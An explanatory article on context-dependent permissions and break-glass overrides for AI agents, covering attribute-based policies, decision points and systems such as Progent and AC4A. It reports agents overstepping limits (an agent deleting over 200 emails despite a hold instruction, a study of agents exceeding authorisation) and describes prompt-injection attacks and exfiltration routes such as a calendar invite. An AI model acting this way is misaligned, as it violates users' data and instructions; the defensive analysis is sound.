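# Context-dependent permissions and emergency overrides for AI agents

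## Access control, AI agents and the emergency override

Access control is the branch of computer security that determines who may do what to which data and machines. For most of its history, requests for access came from people, or from programs that ran the same way every time. An AI agent is a newer kind of requester. It is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal by choosing and calling tools, such as a mail service, a database or a command line. Its operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent and answers for it, has to decide what it may access. A sensible decision often depends on circumstances, such as the time of day, whether the agent is working on a test system or a live one, and whether it is handling public statistics or health data.

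Rules that depend on circumstances will eventually block something urgent. Hospitals had this problem long before AI agents existed, and many adopted an emergency override called "break-glass" access, which lets clinicians override a refusal immediately but requires them to account for it afterwards. Whether agents should have a similar override is a harder question, and the answer depends on some ideas much older than language models.

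### The guard at the door

Much of the vocabulary of access control goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which describes a wall around every object worth protecting, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. The guard has to know who may enter, and visitors need a reliable way to prove who they are. Proving identity is called authentication, and deciding whether that person may do a particular thing is called authorisation. A nurse who logs in with a badge and a PIN has authenticated herself, but the system must still decide whether she may open a given patient's record. A hospital that treated the two as the same would let any genuine employee read anything. The policy is the set of rules the guard applies, which state what actions are allowed and under what conditions.

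Saltzer and Schroeder also listed design principles, two of which recur in nearly everything written since about agents. Least privilege means that every user and program should have no more authority than the job requires. In their airline example, a reservations clerk can book and cancel seats for people whose names he can supply, but the airline may not want him to print the whole passenger list, so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management. Least privilege limits the damage from accidents and leaves investigators fewer programs to examine after a misuse. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority behind it may have changed.

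The trouble with emergencies starts with a third principle, fail-safe defaults, under which the guard refuses any request that no rule permits. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that this makes mistakes easier to notice. An error in a rule that grants access tends to cause a wrongful refusal, which people notice quickly, while an error in a rule that excludes people tends to let someone in, perhaps without anybody ever noticing. The argument is a good one, but it accepts wrongful refusals, which are a nuisance in a payroll office and can be much more serious at a patient's bedside.

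### One nurse, one ward, one shift

Suppose a hospital wants a nurse to see the records of patients on her own ward, and only during her shift. The traditional tool is role-based access control (RBAC), which attaches permissions to roles such as nurse or administrator and assigns people to those roles. It suits organisations where staff come and go quickly but the permissions of each job change slowly. Here, a single "nurse" role is too broad. Giving her one role for cardiology and another for the day shift doesn't help, because permissions from several roles add up, and the hospital wants both conditions to hold at once. It needs a separate role for each combination of ward and shift. With twelve wards and three shifts, that makes 36 nurse roles, and somebody has to move people between them at every change of shift. If the hospital also requires recent privacy training, the number doubles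 to 72.

Specialists call this role explosion. *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control* (Kuhn, Coyne and Weil, 2010) puts the worst case at 2^n roles for n yes-or-no conditions, so ten conditions can require 1,024 roles.

Attribute-based access control (ABAC) takes the conditions out of the roles and puts them into rules. The standard definition comes from a guide by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Special Publication 800-162. In the definition that Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, give there, ABAC grants or denies a subject's request to perform an operation on an object on the basis of

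- attributes assigned to the subject, meaning the requester;
- attributes assigned to the object, meaning the data or system the requester wants to use;
- environment conditions, which are independent of both, such as the time, the location or the current threat level;
- a set of policies written in terms of those attributes and conditions.

The hospital can now express what it wants in one rule: a nurse may read a record if her ward matches the patient's and the current time falls within her shift. The rule covers all twelve wards and all three shifts because it compares values instead of listing them. When the nurse moves to oncology, an administrator changes only her ward attribute. In this model a role is just another attribute, which is why Hu and colleagues regard RBAC as, in some ways, a special case of ABAC.

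ABAC's flexibility creates a serious problem for anyone who must later explain what an agent could have done. Under RBAC, an auditor can look up a role and read its permissions. Kuhn and colleagues point out that an auditor of an ABAC system may have to run a large set of rules in exactly the order the system applies them, and may be unable to determine the exposure of a given job at all. The number of rules can also grow to the same 2^n.

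Kuhn and colleagues propose putting stable facts, such as position, into roles and changeable ones, such as the time of day, into rules. With four stable and six changeable attributes, the maximum falls from 1,024 to 16 roles plus 64 rules. These are worst-case calculations, not counts from a working system, and they assume that every role uses the same 64 rules. If each role needed its own 64, there would again be 1,024. The more durable part of the proposal is the version they call role-centric, in which a user receives only the permissions that appear in both the role and the applicable rules (P ∩ R). Context can then remove permissions but never add any, so a person can read the role to see the most that a user could be allowed to do.

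### When the requester is an agent

The NIST definition does not exclude AI agents. Hu and colleagues allow the subject to be a "non-person entity", and add that a computer must perform every operation on behalf of a person or organisation with the authority for it. An AI agent is still an unusual subject because of how it acts.

The software around the model shows it a list of tools with descriptions. To use one, the model produces a structured request, called a tool call, that names the tool and supplies its arguments. The software executes the request and returns the result as text, which can influence the model's next choice. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, count both a payment and a harmless-looking read as tool calls, since both need authorisation. They also insist that the model's choice of a tool is only a proposal.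 Authority has to come from the system around the model, where a decision point evaluates the policy and an enforcement point allows or blocks the call.

An agent's authority usually takes the form of a grant. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) use "grant" to mean the part of a user's authority that the user delegates to an agent for a task, under stated conditions and within the organisation's policy. An approval is narrower. It is an explicit yes from the user or a designated reviewer to a sensitive action or to a wider grant. An agent can have a tool available without having a grant or an approval to use it. Zhou and Zhang find three ways that agents, unlike ordinary software, strain this arrangement.

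An AI agent receives a goal and chooses how to pursue it while it runs, whereas a program using a conventional service account (a login for software) runs stable code against resources that someone fixed beforehand. Zhou and Zhang's running example is an assistant that must prepare a report from approved records and send it to one recipient. It could process the records locally, or it could fetch a broader dataset and pass it to an outside analysis service. The outside plan may need every permission it requests, so a check limited to whether a plan needs its permissions would approve it, even though the local plan does the same job with less disclosure. Least privilege therefore has to apply to the choice of plan. In Zhou and Zhang's notation, the agent should look for a plan π that is good enough for the goal and whose required permissions A(π) lie within the grant G, that is, A(π) ⊆ G.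 If it finds none, it can request a wider grant, accept a reduced result or ask for clarification. In practice, an agent often has to explore its environment before it knows which plans exist, and this exploration also requires permissions.

Agents also read untrusted text while deciding what to do. Ordinary software keeps instructions separate from data, but a language model receives both as text. Suppose an assistant is allowed to send a report to the partner organisation's contact. A trusted directory identifies that contact as Alice, while a retrieved document contains an instruction to copy Bob as well. The directory identifies the recipient already permitted, but the document's instruction would add another without any authority to do so. Attackers exploit this weakness by planting instructions in web pages or emails, a technique known as prompt injection. Surapani and colleagues class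 it as a way to bypass authorisation, because the agent acts on outside content with the user's authority. Restricting the format of answers from outside sources does not solve the problem. Zhou and Zhang observe that even a "yes" can release confidential data if the question was whether a draft is approved for external release.

Finally, an agent's work can outlast the conditions under which someone approved it. A message may still be waiting in a queue after its recipient has changed or the user has withdrawn consent. Saltzer and Schroeder described a similar problem with revoking access to a file while somebody is using it. Letting the user finish may expose sensitive data, but cutting the user off may badly disrupt the work. With agents, the problem extends across several services. If a purchase request times out, revoking the agent's permission blocks a second attempt, but the first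 may already have gone through. Many services guard against duplicate orders by checking whether a request has the same identifier as an earlier one. An agent that replans after the timeout may split the order or switch to another tool, and then the identifier no longer matches.

Zhou and Zhang support these claims with worked examples but give no failure rates. The examples show that a permission that is correct at the start of a task can be wrong ten minutes later, which is a good reason to check each call against current circumstances. However, each condition added to a policy is another reason a call might be refused.

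### Breaking the glass

The name comes from old manual fire alarms. The security company Forcepoint's *In Case of Emergency* explains that the user had to break a pane before activating the alarm, and that accidental contact was too weak to break it. A person could break the pane without a key or a supervisor, but had to do it deliberately and left broken glass behind.

In a hospital, a break-glass procedure lets a practitioner see all or part of a patient's record in an emergency when the normal rules would deny access. Preuveneers and Joosen (2014), in *Federated Privileged Identity Management for Break-the-Glass*, require this access to be temporary, auditable and attributable to an authenticated user. Suppose the nurse's shift has ended and a patient from another ward collapses in front of her. She asks for the record and the system refuses. The paper's sample screen shows a warning that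 the user is about to override patient security and that the system will log everything she does next as an exception. The nurse enters her name and password again, types a reason and gets access.

The conditions support one another. A reviewer has nobody to question unless the user is identified, and without a time limit, one emergency becomes a standing permission. Rhode Island's regulations forbid emergency access from lasting longer than the emergency, according to *Temporary Emergency Access* by RIQI, the state's health information exchange. The audit takes the place of prior approval. Users are restrained by the knowledge "that they will have to justify and face the consequences later", as *A Case Study of Break the Glass in Healthcare* puts it, so the restraint depends on how likely it is that someone will review the access.

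Povey, whom Preuveneers and Joosen credit as one of the first to argue for break-glass, held that better rules would not make it unnecessary, because no organisation can anticipate every request and condition. However expressive its policy language becomes, a gap remains between what it needs and what the mechanism can enforce. That seems right for real emergencies, but some uses of break-glass meet foreseeable needs. In one of Preuveneers and Joosen's Belgian cases, a general practitioner who has finished a turn at an out-of-hours centre must use break-glass to reread his own report and discuss it with the patient's regular doctor. A better rule would cover this. In the United States, according to the American Medical Association (AMA), the same function guards the charts of certain patients under heightened restrictions, and the user has to document a specific business reason, which need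 not be an emergency. A count of break-glass uses therefore mixes true emergencies with gaps in the policy and routine work on sensitive records.

### Two meanings of "override"

Writers on AI agents use "override" in two opposite senses. In a break-glass override, a person temporarily gets permission for an action that the policy would otherwise deny, and the exception is recorded. The word can also mean stopping an agent, where a person takes away an ability that the policy had allowed. Below, "override" refers only to break-glass, and the second sense is called a "stop".

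*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes an override for agent systems. Its broker executes an agent's changes only under a valid certificate and refuses them when something fails, for instance when a network outage cuts off the service that reports revoked permissions. In such cases, a certified human operator can sign an emergency request, which the broker verifies and then checks against a separate emergency policy. The agent never holds the credentials for this path. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) uses "override" more broadly. The functions of its "Human Override Interface" include approving an action beforehand, pausing or stopping the agent at any time, taking direct control of it, and inspecting an action afterward.

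The distinction matters because the two kinds of mistake do different harm. A wrongful override exposes data or changes a system that the policy was protecting. A wrongful stop leaves work undone, which is usually less harmful, though not if the agent was halfway through moving a database. This is a case for making stops easier to invoke than overrides. However, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) questions whether kill switches and rollbacks will always work on agents that act faster than people can follow and sometimes take irreversible steps. There may be more time to intervene when the problem is overreach, meaning that an agent acts outside what its user or operator authorised. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports a study of agents that gradually exceeded their limits through small, sensible-looking steps, in which a simple monitor flagged most violations three or four steps ahead.

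Both kinds of intervention still depend on correctly identifying who is giving the order. *The Law of Stop* also describes an agent that took orders from a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. On his instructions, it shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges to him. Because authentication had failed, he was able to both stop the agent and widen his own authority in the same conversation.

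## How a permission decision is made when an agent calls a tool

A policy has no effect until some component compares a particular tool call with it. The usual division of labour comes from XACML (eXtensible Access Control Markup Language), a standard language for attribute-based policies. The standards body OASIS approved its third version in January 2013. Preuveneers and Joosen used its parts to control general practitioners' access to patient records, and Surapani and colleagues use the same terms for agents. A single call passes through the parts in this order:

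1. The enforcement point intercepts the call before it reaches the tool.
2. A translator, the context handler, puts the call into the terms of the policy, because a rule about "writing to production" cannot be matched directly against a function named `update_config`.
3. The decision point finds the rules that apply and evaluates them. It takes them from a policy store, which administrators maintain.
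4. If a rule depends on a fact that is missing from the call, an attribute source looks it up, for example in a ticketing system. (XACML's name for this part is the policy information point.)
5. The decision point returns its answer, sometimes with an obligation attached, such as notifying an administrator. The enforcement point lets the call through or blocks it, and carries out the obligation.

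The decision is a function D(s, a, r, e) of the attributes of the subject, action, resource and environment, and it returns permit or deny. XACML adds two more values, one for a request that no policy covers and one for an evaluation that fails. The designer has to decide what the enforcement point does in each of these two cases.

Several rules can match the same request and disagree, so the policy also needs a method for combining them. Under deny-overrides, one matching deny rule defeats any number of matching allow rules. Default deny, the fail-safe default of Saltzer and Schroeder, covers the case where nothing matches. Write q for the request (s, a, r, e), P₁ to Pₘ for the conditions of the allow rules and N₁ to Nₙ for those of the deny rules. Together the two conventions give

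D(q) = permit ⇔ (P₁(q) ∨ … ∨ Pₘ(q)) ∧ ¬(N₁(q) ∨ … ∨ Nₙ(q)).

Under deny-overrides, a tool call is permitted only if at least one allow rule matches and no deny rule does. The order of the rules doesn't matter, and adding a deny rule can never widen access. Some systems instead apply the first rule that matches, so reordering the rules can change which calls are permitted.

### Three requests in one night

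Suppose an online shop runs an operations agent that repairs its servers during night-time outages. Its policy has three rules.

- Rule 1 (allow): the agent may read server logs at any time.
- Rule 2 (allow): the agent may write to production, the live systems that customers use, if an incident ticket is open and the time is within the on-call window, 22:00 to 06:00.
- Rule 3 (deny): the agent may not write to data unless the data carries the label "not personal".

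Every permitted write also carries an obligation to log the change and notify the engineer on call. One evening the checkout page starts to fail, and the agent makes three requests.

| Request | Time | Ticket | Data label | Rules that match | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the checkout server's logs | 21:15 | none | none needed | 1 | Permit |
| Raise the payment server's connection limit | 02:40 | open | not personal | 2 | Permit, log and notify |
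| Correct damaged rows in the customer address table | 02:55 | open | personal | 2 and 3 | Deny |

The first request needs no ticket. The second call contains only the server's name and the new limit, so the attribute source has to supply the time, the state of the ticket and the label. Rule 2 would allow the write in the third request, but Rule 3 also matches, and a denial overrides a permission. If somebody had closed the ticket at 02:50, the system would have denied the third request by default, even without Rule 3.

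The wording of Rule 3 matters more than it may seem to. Had it forbidden writes to data labelled "personal", a table that nobody had labelled would have escaped it, and Rule 2 would have permitted the write. As it stands, the rule treats a missing label as a reason to refuse. Missing and contradictory facts are common enough that Rumpole, an access-control model that Preuveneers and Joosen review, replaces true and false with four values: true, false, both and unknown. (Whether a label is correct in the first place is a separate problem.)

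The third refusal follows the policy exactly, but if the damaged addresses are crashing the checkout, it also keeps the shop offline by blocking the repair the agent has found.

Checking every call this way takes little computing time. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) measured decision times in single-digit microseconds for the core of the policy engine. A query to an outside ticketing system would take far longer.

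### Why the check sits outside the model

The model might not follow the three rules if they were only written into its instructions, although that approach would be simpler. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her main inbox. According to TechBriefly (2026), she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had performed well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but on the real one it deleted more than 200 emails. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

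According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue's explanation is that the agent lost the instruction during context compaction. (The database describes an attempt to delete emails but doesn't say how many.) A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that compaction compresses a long session's text when it reaches that limit. The main inbox was much larger than the test one. Yue had also removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find, but was not sure she had found them all.

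The diagnosis comes only from Yue, but the weakness it describes is real. Her restriction was text in the same context as the emails, so anything that shortened or outweighed that text could remove the restriction. A rule at a decision point is outside the context, so an enforcement point that allowed reading and blocked deletion would have protected the large inbox as well as the small one. The agent afterwards apologised and promised that it would not happen again, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, but that promise was also text with no enforcement behind it.

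A single inbox case is little evidence of how often agents exceed their users' instructions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, a study from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and UNC-Chapel Hill. They collected 44 documented cases of agents going beyond their instructions, rebuilt them as executable tasks, and varied the setting, the stakes and the source of pressure to reach 286 tasks. For each task, they recorded the instruction, the criteria for completing it, and the actions that would be overreach. In one task, the user asks for help with a compilation error and lets the agent consult a forum, but posting there from the user's account counts as overreach.

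Four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort, attempted all 286 tasks in three agent frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. The test environment deliberately left the forbidden action possible, but it also included a permitted way to finish the task and a simulated user who answered the agent's questions. A language model judged each run. In a sample of 100 runs, a human annotator agreed with 97 of the model's verdicts on overreach.

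Agents overreached in 19.2% of runs, with rates ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model, reasoning effort and framework. More reasoning made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). Runs that completed the task were about as likely to contain overreach (19.1%) as runs overall. In one run, a model that had to find a sales target in its workspace searched the user's home directory instead and read a private finance file. A rule confining reads to the workspace would have stopped that regardless of the model's reasoning.

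In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overreached in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6% under malicious injected instructions. A filter that catches only malicious text would therefore miss much of the overreach.

The 19.2% is not a rate for everyday use. Every task is based on a case in which an agent had already overreached, and the researchers built pressure into the tasks. But they counted only the actions on their lists, so the figure leaves out other kinds of overreach. The study does measure well how agents behave when the instruction is the only boundary, as it was for Yue.

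Better training may lower these rates. Surapani and colleagues argue that a failure rate of a few per cent is tolerable for text quality but not for irreversible actions, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the probability that at least one of fifty succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A decision point always returns the same decision for the same request and attributes. But it protects only the calls that pass through it, and an agent may have built-in tools whose calls never reach a separate checking program.

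### Rules about calls, rules about resources

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), the most thoroughly measured system of this kind, sits between the agent and its tools. Its rules name a tool and set conditions on the arguments, such as allowing the agent to send Slack messages only to `alice`. Forbid rules take effect before allow rules, and Progent blocks any call that matches neither, as in the formula above. By default, it responds to a blocked call with an error message that gives the reason, so that the agent can try another way. It can also stop the agent or consult the user instead.

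Progent's running example shows why the rules have to change during a task. A user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in Alice's to-do email. At first, the policy allows only a search for that email. The task is to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the agent now needs permission to read mail and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy can limit posts to that one recipient. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. Progent blocks the resulting call because no rule allows the agent to send email.

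A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes later changes. Planted text could mislead this model too, so a separate program compares each proposed policy with the current one. The new policy takes effect automatically only if it allows no call that the current policy forbids. Any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval. The program uses an SMT solver, which determines whether a logical formula can be true, so the comparison covers every possible tool-call argument rather than a sample. In the tests, 6% of updates were expansions.

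On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in banking, Slack, travel and office tasks, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, it cut the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed legitimate tasks at about the same rate as without protection. With other models as the agent, the completion rate stayed level or dropped slightly, but it rose under attack.

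Those figures come from tests in which Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the protection came entirely from the policies that the model wrote. When a security-conscious reviewer checked the first policy and every expansion, attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero. The main tests used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. With Claude Sonnet 4, which resists planted instructions better, attack success fell from 6.8% to 0.5%. Progent cannot stop an attack that stays within the permitted calls, such as a planted review that steers the agent to the wrong hotel. Shi and colleagues left two such tasks out of their tests.

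Rules about a tool's name and arguments are limited because several tools may reach the same data. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to the data instead. An application arranges its resources in a tree, so that a calendar contains years, which contain months, which contain days. A permission pairs a place in the tree with an action, such as reading January 2026. When the agent makes a call, a function supplied by the application lists the permissions the call needs. AC4A subtracts the permissions the agent holds and allows the call only if nothing is left over. If an agent with permission to read only January requests events from 1 January to 15 February, AC4A refuses the call and shows the user that permission for 1 to 15 February is missing.

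All of this depends on the application describing its own calls correctly. If the calendar's function labels a call as reading January when it actually reads into February, AC4A will enforce the wrong requirement and cannot detect the error. Sharma and Grossman's sample function treats a call as a read unless its name contains a word such as "create", "add", "update" or "edit", so it would treat a call named `delete_events` as a read. For agents that use web pages, AC4A hides the elements the agent has no permission to see but leaves unmapped elements visible, which reverses default deny. Sharma and Grossman demonstrate the system on tic-tac-toe and a flight booking but report no attack rates, so it cannot be compared with Progent's figures.

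### How a restriction gets lost

A company forbids its agent to email anyone outside the firm, and an administrator implements this as a deny rule on the `send_email` tool. The agent then creates a calendar event, pastes a confidential summary into the description and adds an outside address as an attendee. The calendar service sends the invitation, including the summary, to that address. The deny rule does not match because the agent called a tool with a different name.

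One remedy is to describe effects more finely. *AuthorityLens* (2026) distinguishes creating an event without invitations from adding an attendee, who then receives one. Another is to write rules about consequences. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, uses categories such as "send or publish information", so a reply to a calendar invitation falls under the same rule as an outgoing message. This approach requires sorting tools into categories, which Yan had a language model do from the tools' names and descriptions. Yan then simulated a rule of "never" for each category, and the rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have stopped. The test set deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the rate for a typical collection may be lower, but Yan concludes that the classifier is not reliable enough to be a security boundary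 on its own.

Overlapping rules can cover some of these gaps. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a compiler that turns written policies into rules on tool calls. One attack in its tests used a tool that the relevant prohibition didn't cover, but a broader rule blocked the call because the user had not requested the action.

Restrictions also disappear later, when a system turns a correct policy into a credential. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, the user allows the agent to send one summary to Alice, and the policy records both the content and the recipient. The system then issues a credential that permits sending mail but specifies neither. When the agent uses it to write to Bob, the mail service finds the credential genuine and delivers the unauthorized message, even though every component has applied its own rule correctly.

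Zhou and Zhang state the condition that this arrangement breaks:

α(ℰ(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧.

P is the approved policy, and M(P) stands for the credentials and checks that implement it. ℰ(M(P)) is everything those controls would let happen. The mapping α translates those effects into the policy's own terms, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy allows. The condition requires the policy to allow every effect the controls permit. A credential that would let the agent write to Bob therefore violates the condition even if the agent never writes to him. Controls that are too strict satisfy the condition, but they block useful work.

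The outage agent could break the same condition. Suppose the decision point approves the change to the payment server and the system gives the agent a database password that opens every table. Rule 3 is still in the policy store, but nothing applies it to the address table. To prevent this, either the enforcement point has to inspect each database command, or the password must not work on personal data.

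Checking the condition requires knowing what each tool actually does. Zhou and Zhang propose effect contracts, which list the resources a tool may access, the data it may send and to whom, and the changes it may make elsewhere. A contract that lists too many effects blocks legitimate work, and one that omits an effect lets that effect through. Contracts also go out of date, since a tool can start forwarding data to another company without any change to its name or arguments. A program can verify the condition mechanically if the policy and contracts use a simple enough logic, α (the description of what a call touches) never leaves anything out, and the tool has no unmonitored way to act. Few outside services can be inspected closely enough to confirm the last two requirements.

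### Fixed rules or rules that depend on context

A fixed rule can't suit every situation, even if it leaves fewer places for a decision to go wrong. If the shop never let its agent write to production, the agent would be useless at 02:40, but if it always did, the agent would have the same power on a quiet afternoon, when there is nothing to repair and no engineer is watching for its changes. Shi and colleagues use email to argue that a policy broad enough for every task is too broad to stop attacks, while one written for a single task is too narrow for the rest. An agent needs permission to send a message if the user wants to update Alice, but when the task is to summarise unread mail, the same permission gives an attacker a way to take the inbox.

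Their measurements support this. On AgentDojo, a policy fitted to the task at the start and then left unchanged cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 2.5%, and updating the policy during the task lowered the rate to 1.0%. Nearly all the protection came from fitting the policy to the task at the start, at least on a benchmark where many requests state their goal clearly.

The objection to context-dependent rules is that they are harder to predict, test and explain. The shop's policy depends on the ticket, the time and the label, so there are eight possible combinations, and only one lets the agent write to production. A fixed rule would give an engineer a single yes or no. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its policies, and that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand.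 Automatic classification also makes decisions harder to predict. When Yan ran the classifier ten times on each of ten difficult tools, five of the tools received different action labels on different runs.

Tallam makes the opposite criticism, that ordinary policy engines are too simple. They judge one request at a time, so they miss harmful sequences of permitted steps. For example, the outage agent may read logs at any time. If a log contains customers' names, the agent could copy them into a server setting labelled "not personal", and the engine would allow each call. Tallam proposes that the decision point track the whole session and have more options than allowing or refusing a call, such as narrowing the agent's permissions or undoing a change. That would close the gap, but decisions would be even harder to predict because they would depend on everything the agent had done so far.

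The complexity objection is weaker under deny-overrides, because each deny rule is a guarantee that an auditor can understand without reading the other rules. Rule 3, for example, ensures that the decision point will never approve a write to data without the right label, regardless of the ticket, the time or any rule someone adds later. A solver can compare two policies over every possible call, so nobody has to test every combination by hand. Individual refusals are also easier to explain than a model's choices, because the engine can report which condition failed.

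This reply is convincing for a short policy that people have written and read, but weaker for policies that a language model writes for each task. Progent's solver can prove that a new policy is no broader than the last one, but it cannot prove that the first policy was right, and in automatic mode nobody checks it. Progent partly addresses this with what it calls generic policies, which an organisation writes by hand and which stay fixed throughout a task. If a generic policy forbids a call, no task-specific policy can allow it. For the shop, Rule 3 belongs in that fixed layer, while Rule 2 can still apply or not depending on the ticket and the time.

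## Where the facts about context come from and which can be trusted

The online shop's agent could change the payment server at 02:40 because a ticket was open, the time was within the on-call window and the server's settings were labelled "not personal". If one of those values had been inaccurate, the decision point would have reached the wrong decision even though it applied the policy correctly. This is why NIST bases confidence in access decisions on the accuracy, integrity and timely availability of attributes such as these. *Attribute Considerations for Access Control Systems* (Hu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 2019) adds that some authority has to issue and manage them.

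For an agent, the relevant facts concern the environment, the time, the task and the sensitivity of the data. A system can look up some of these, but a person or a model has to judge the rest.

### Environment and time

The operator's own infrastructure supplies facts about a call's environment, such as which system the call would reach and whether an incident is open. Whoever sets up a server can register it as "production" or "test" in an inventory, and the decision point can look up the label under the server's identity. It should not take the label from the tool call, where the agent could write "test" for a production server. Deployment labels are easy to check because there are few possible values and an engineer can compare the inventory with the servers that customers use. They become wrong when a server's use changes and the inventory isn't updated, for instance when a team starts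 serving customers from a test server and forgets to change its label. Anyone who can edit the inventory can forge a label, so an agent whose permissions depend on the inventory must not be able to edit it.

The ticketing system can confirm that the ticket required by Rule 2 is open, but not that anything is broken. If the agent can open tickets, it can meet the condition itself on any night. The rule should require a ticket opened by an engineer, or by a monitoring system that the agent cannot influence.

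Time is the simplest case. The decision point reads its own clock, synchronises it with outside time servers and ignores any timestamp in the call. The same clock can end a temporary grant. The usual mistakes are simple ones, such as writing a policy's hours without a time zone, so that they shift by an hour every summer. Even with a correct clock, a rule can fail if it uses time as a stand-in for something else. The shop chose 22:00 to 06:00 because an engineer is on call then, but on a night when the rota has a gap, the rule still applies even though no engineer is on call.

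All of these lookups have to work during an outage, which may take down the ticketing system as well as the shop. Hu and colleagues advise keeping a recent copy of attributes for emergencies when the authoritative source is unreachable. Each attribute needs its own maximum age, because an hour-old deployment label is probably still correct, but an hour-old ticket status may be wrong if an engineer has since closed the ticket.

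### Task and data sensitivity

The system can verify part of the task. A login establishes which user made the request, and the system can store the user's exact words. But a language model usually has to interpret what those words cover. If a user asks an agent to "sort out the overdue invoices", the request could cover paying them, disputing them or emailing the suppliers. The model can misread an honest request, and an attacker can plant text that makes an unrelated action look like part of the task.

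The owner of the data normally gives it an initial sensitivity label, such as "public", "internal" or "confidential". A US federal control reproduced in The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5* requires organisations to keep such labels attached to information while it is stored, processed and transmitted. Agents make this difficult because, for example, when an agent summarises a confidential contract, the summary is new text with no label. Zhou and Zhang describe one remedy in a system called Fides, where trusted code around each tool labels the results and passes the labels on.

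If the owner hasn't labelled the data, a model can guess from the content whether it is sensitive. It will probably recognise that a table of home addresses is sensitive. It is unlikely to notice that a calendar entry gives away an unannounced merger, because that depends on facts that aren't in the text.

A cruder method is to track the whole session. Databricks describes a policy that blocks outgoing steps once an agent has read too much sensitive material. Standard labels for this purpose are still immature. In March 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to tools, listed a proposal for trust and sensitivity labels as a draft. Under that proposal, according to an earlier Model Context Protocol post, sensitivity can rise during a session but never fall. This is safe but imprecise, because an agent that opened one confidential file would stay restricted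 even if its next message contained only a meeting time.

### When the agent describes its own request

The central objection to context-dependent rules for agents is that if the model requesting an action also reports its purpose, its risk and the sensitivity of the data, the model can influence whether the action is allowed. This is a problem even if the model isn't malicious. An agent misled by a planted instruction may describe a theft as a refund because the text it has read makes the transfer look like one.

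Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* that a separate component should judge access, because attackers can manipulate the agent's main model. The paper is a position paper and reports no experiment. Separation is only a partial remedy, because a second model that reads the same poisoned email may also be misled. The judging component's inputs therefore matter at least as much as the model it runs on.

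Under the Model Context Protocol, the server that offers a tool also describes it, and can mark it as read-only. Software that relies on the mark may then skip asking the user for confirmation. A dishonest server can mark a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files, so the specification requires software to distrust these marks unless it trusts the server. The default assumption is that an unmarked tool can change things, destroy them and reach outside systems.

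A false "read-only" mark can cause the user to lose files, while a false "destructive" mark only leads to an unnecessary question. A system can therefore accept warnings from almost anyone, but it should accept assurances of safety only from sources it has reason to trust.

### Evidence and authority

An agent that couldn't use anything it learned during a task would be nearly useless, yet a strict reading of the objection would require this. Zhou and Zhang avoid the problem by letting an agent make choices within a grant based on suitable evidence, while requiring that any expansion of the grant come from a source with the authority to expand it.

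In the report-sending example, using the directory to identify Alice resolves a choice, while following the document's instruction to send Bob a copy would expand the grant. The document may be accurate about Bob's job and his interest in the report, but that doesn't authorize sending him a copy.

Even with this distinction, false evidence can cause harm. Anyone who can edit the directory can replace Alice's address with an attacker's, and the agent will send the report there without exceeding its grant. But the damage is limited to one report and one recipient. False evidence can affect only the choices the grant leaves open, so a narrow grant limits the harm it can do.

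Users can also delegate some authority in advance. For example, a user might let the agent follow instructions in a manager's task list, but only for a bounded set of actions. The system has to record where each instruction came from, and this information is easily lost when an agent condenses its notes. Condensing can also widen an approval, as when "the director approved sending this to Alice" becomes "the director approved sending this".

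Surapani and colleagues express the same idea with two graphs. A delegation graph records who passed authority to whom, and a provenance graph records where content came from and where it can flow. Deciding whether to allow a tool call requires both. An email inbox appears in the delegation graph as a resource the agent needs authority to read, and in the provenance graph as a source of text that has no authority over the agent. It is hard for any automatic system to decide which role a piece of text plays, and three designs use a language model for part of this decision.

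### Conseca: a policy written from trusted context

Conseca keeps untrusted text away from the model that writes the rules. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, built a prototype for an agent that manages files and email on a Linux computer. It works as follows:

1. The user gives the agent a task.
2. A language model receives the request, the tool documentation, some example policies and the trusted context. In the prototype, the trusted context consists of usernames, email addresses and categories, the names of files and directories, the time and the date. It excludes the contents of emails and files.
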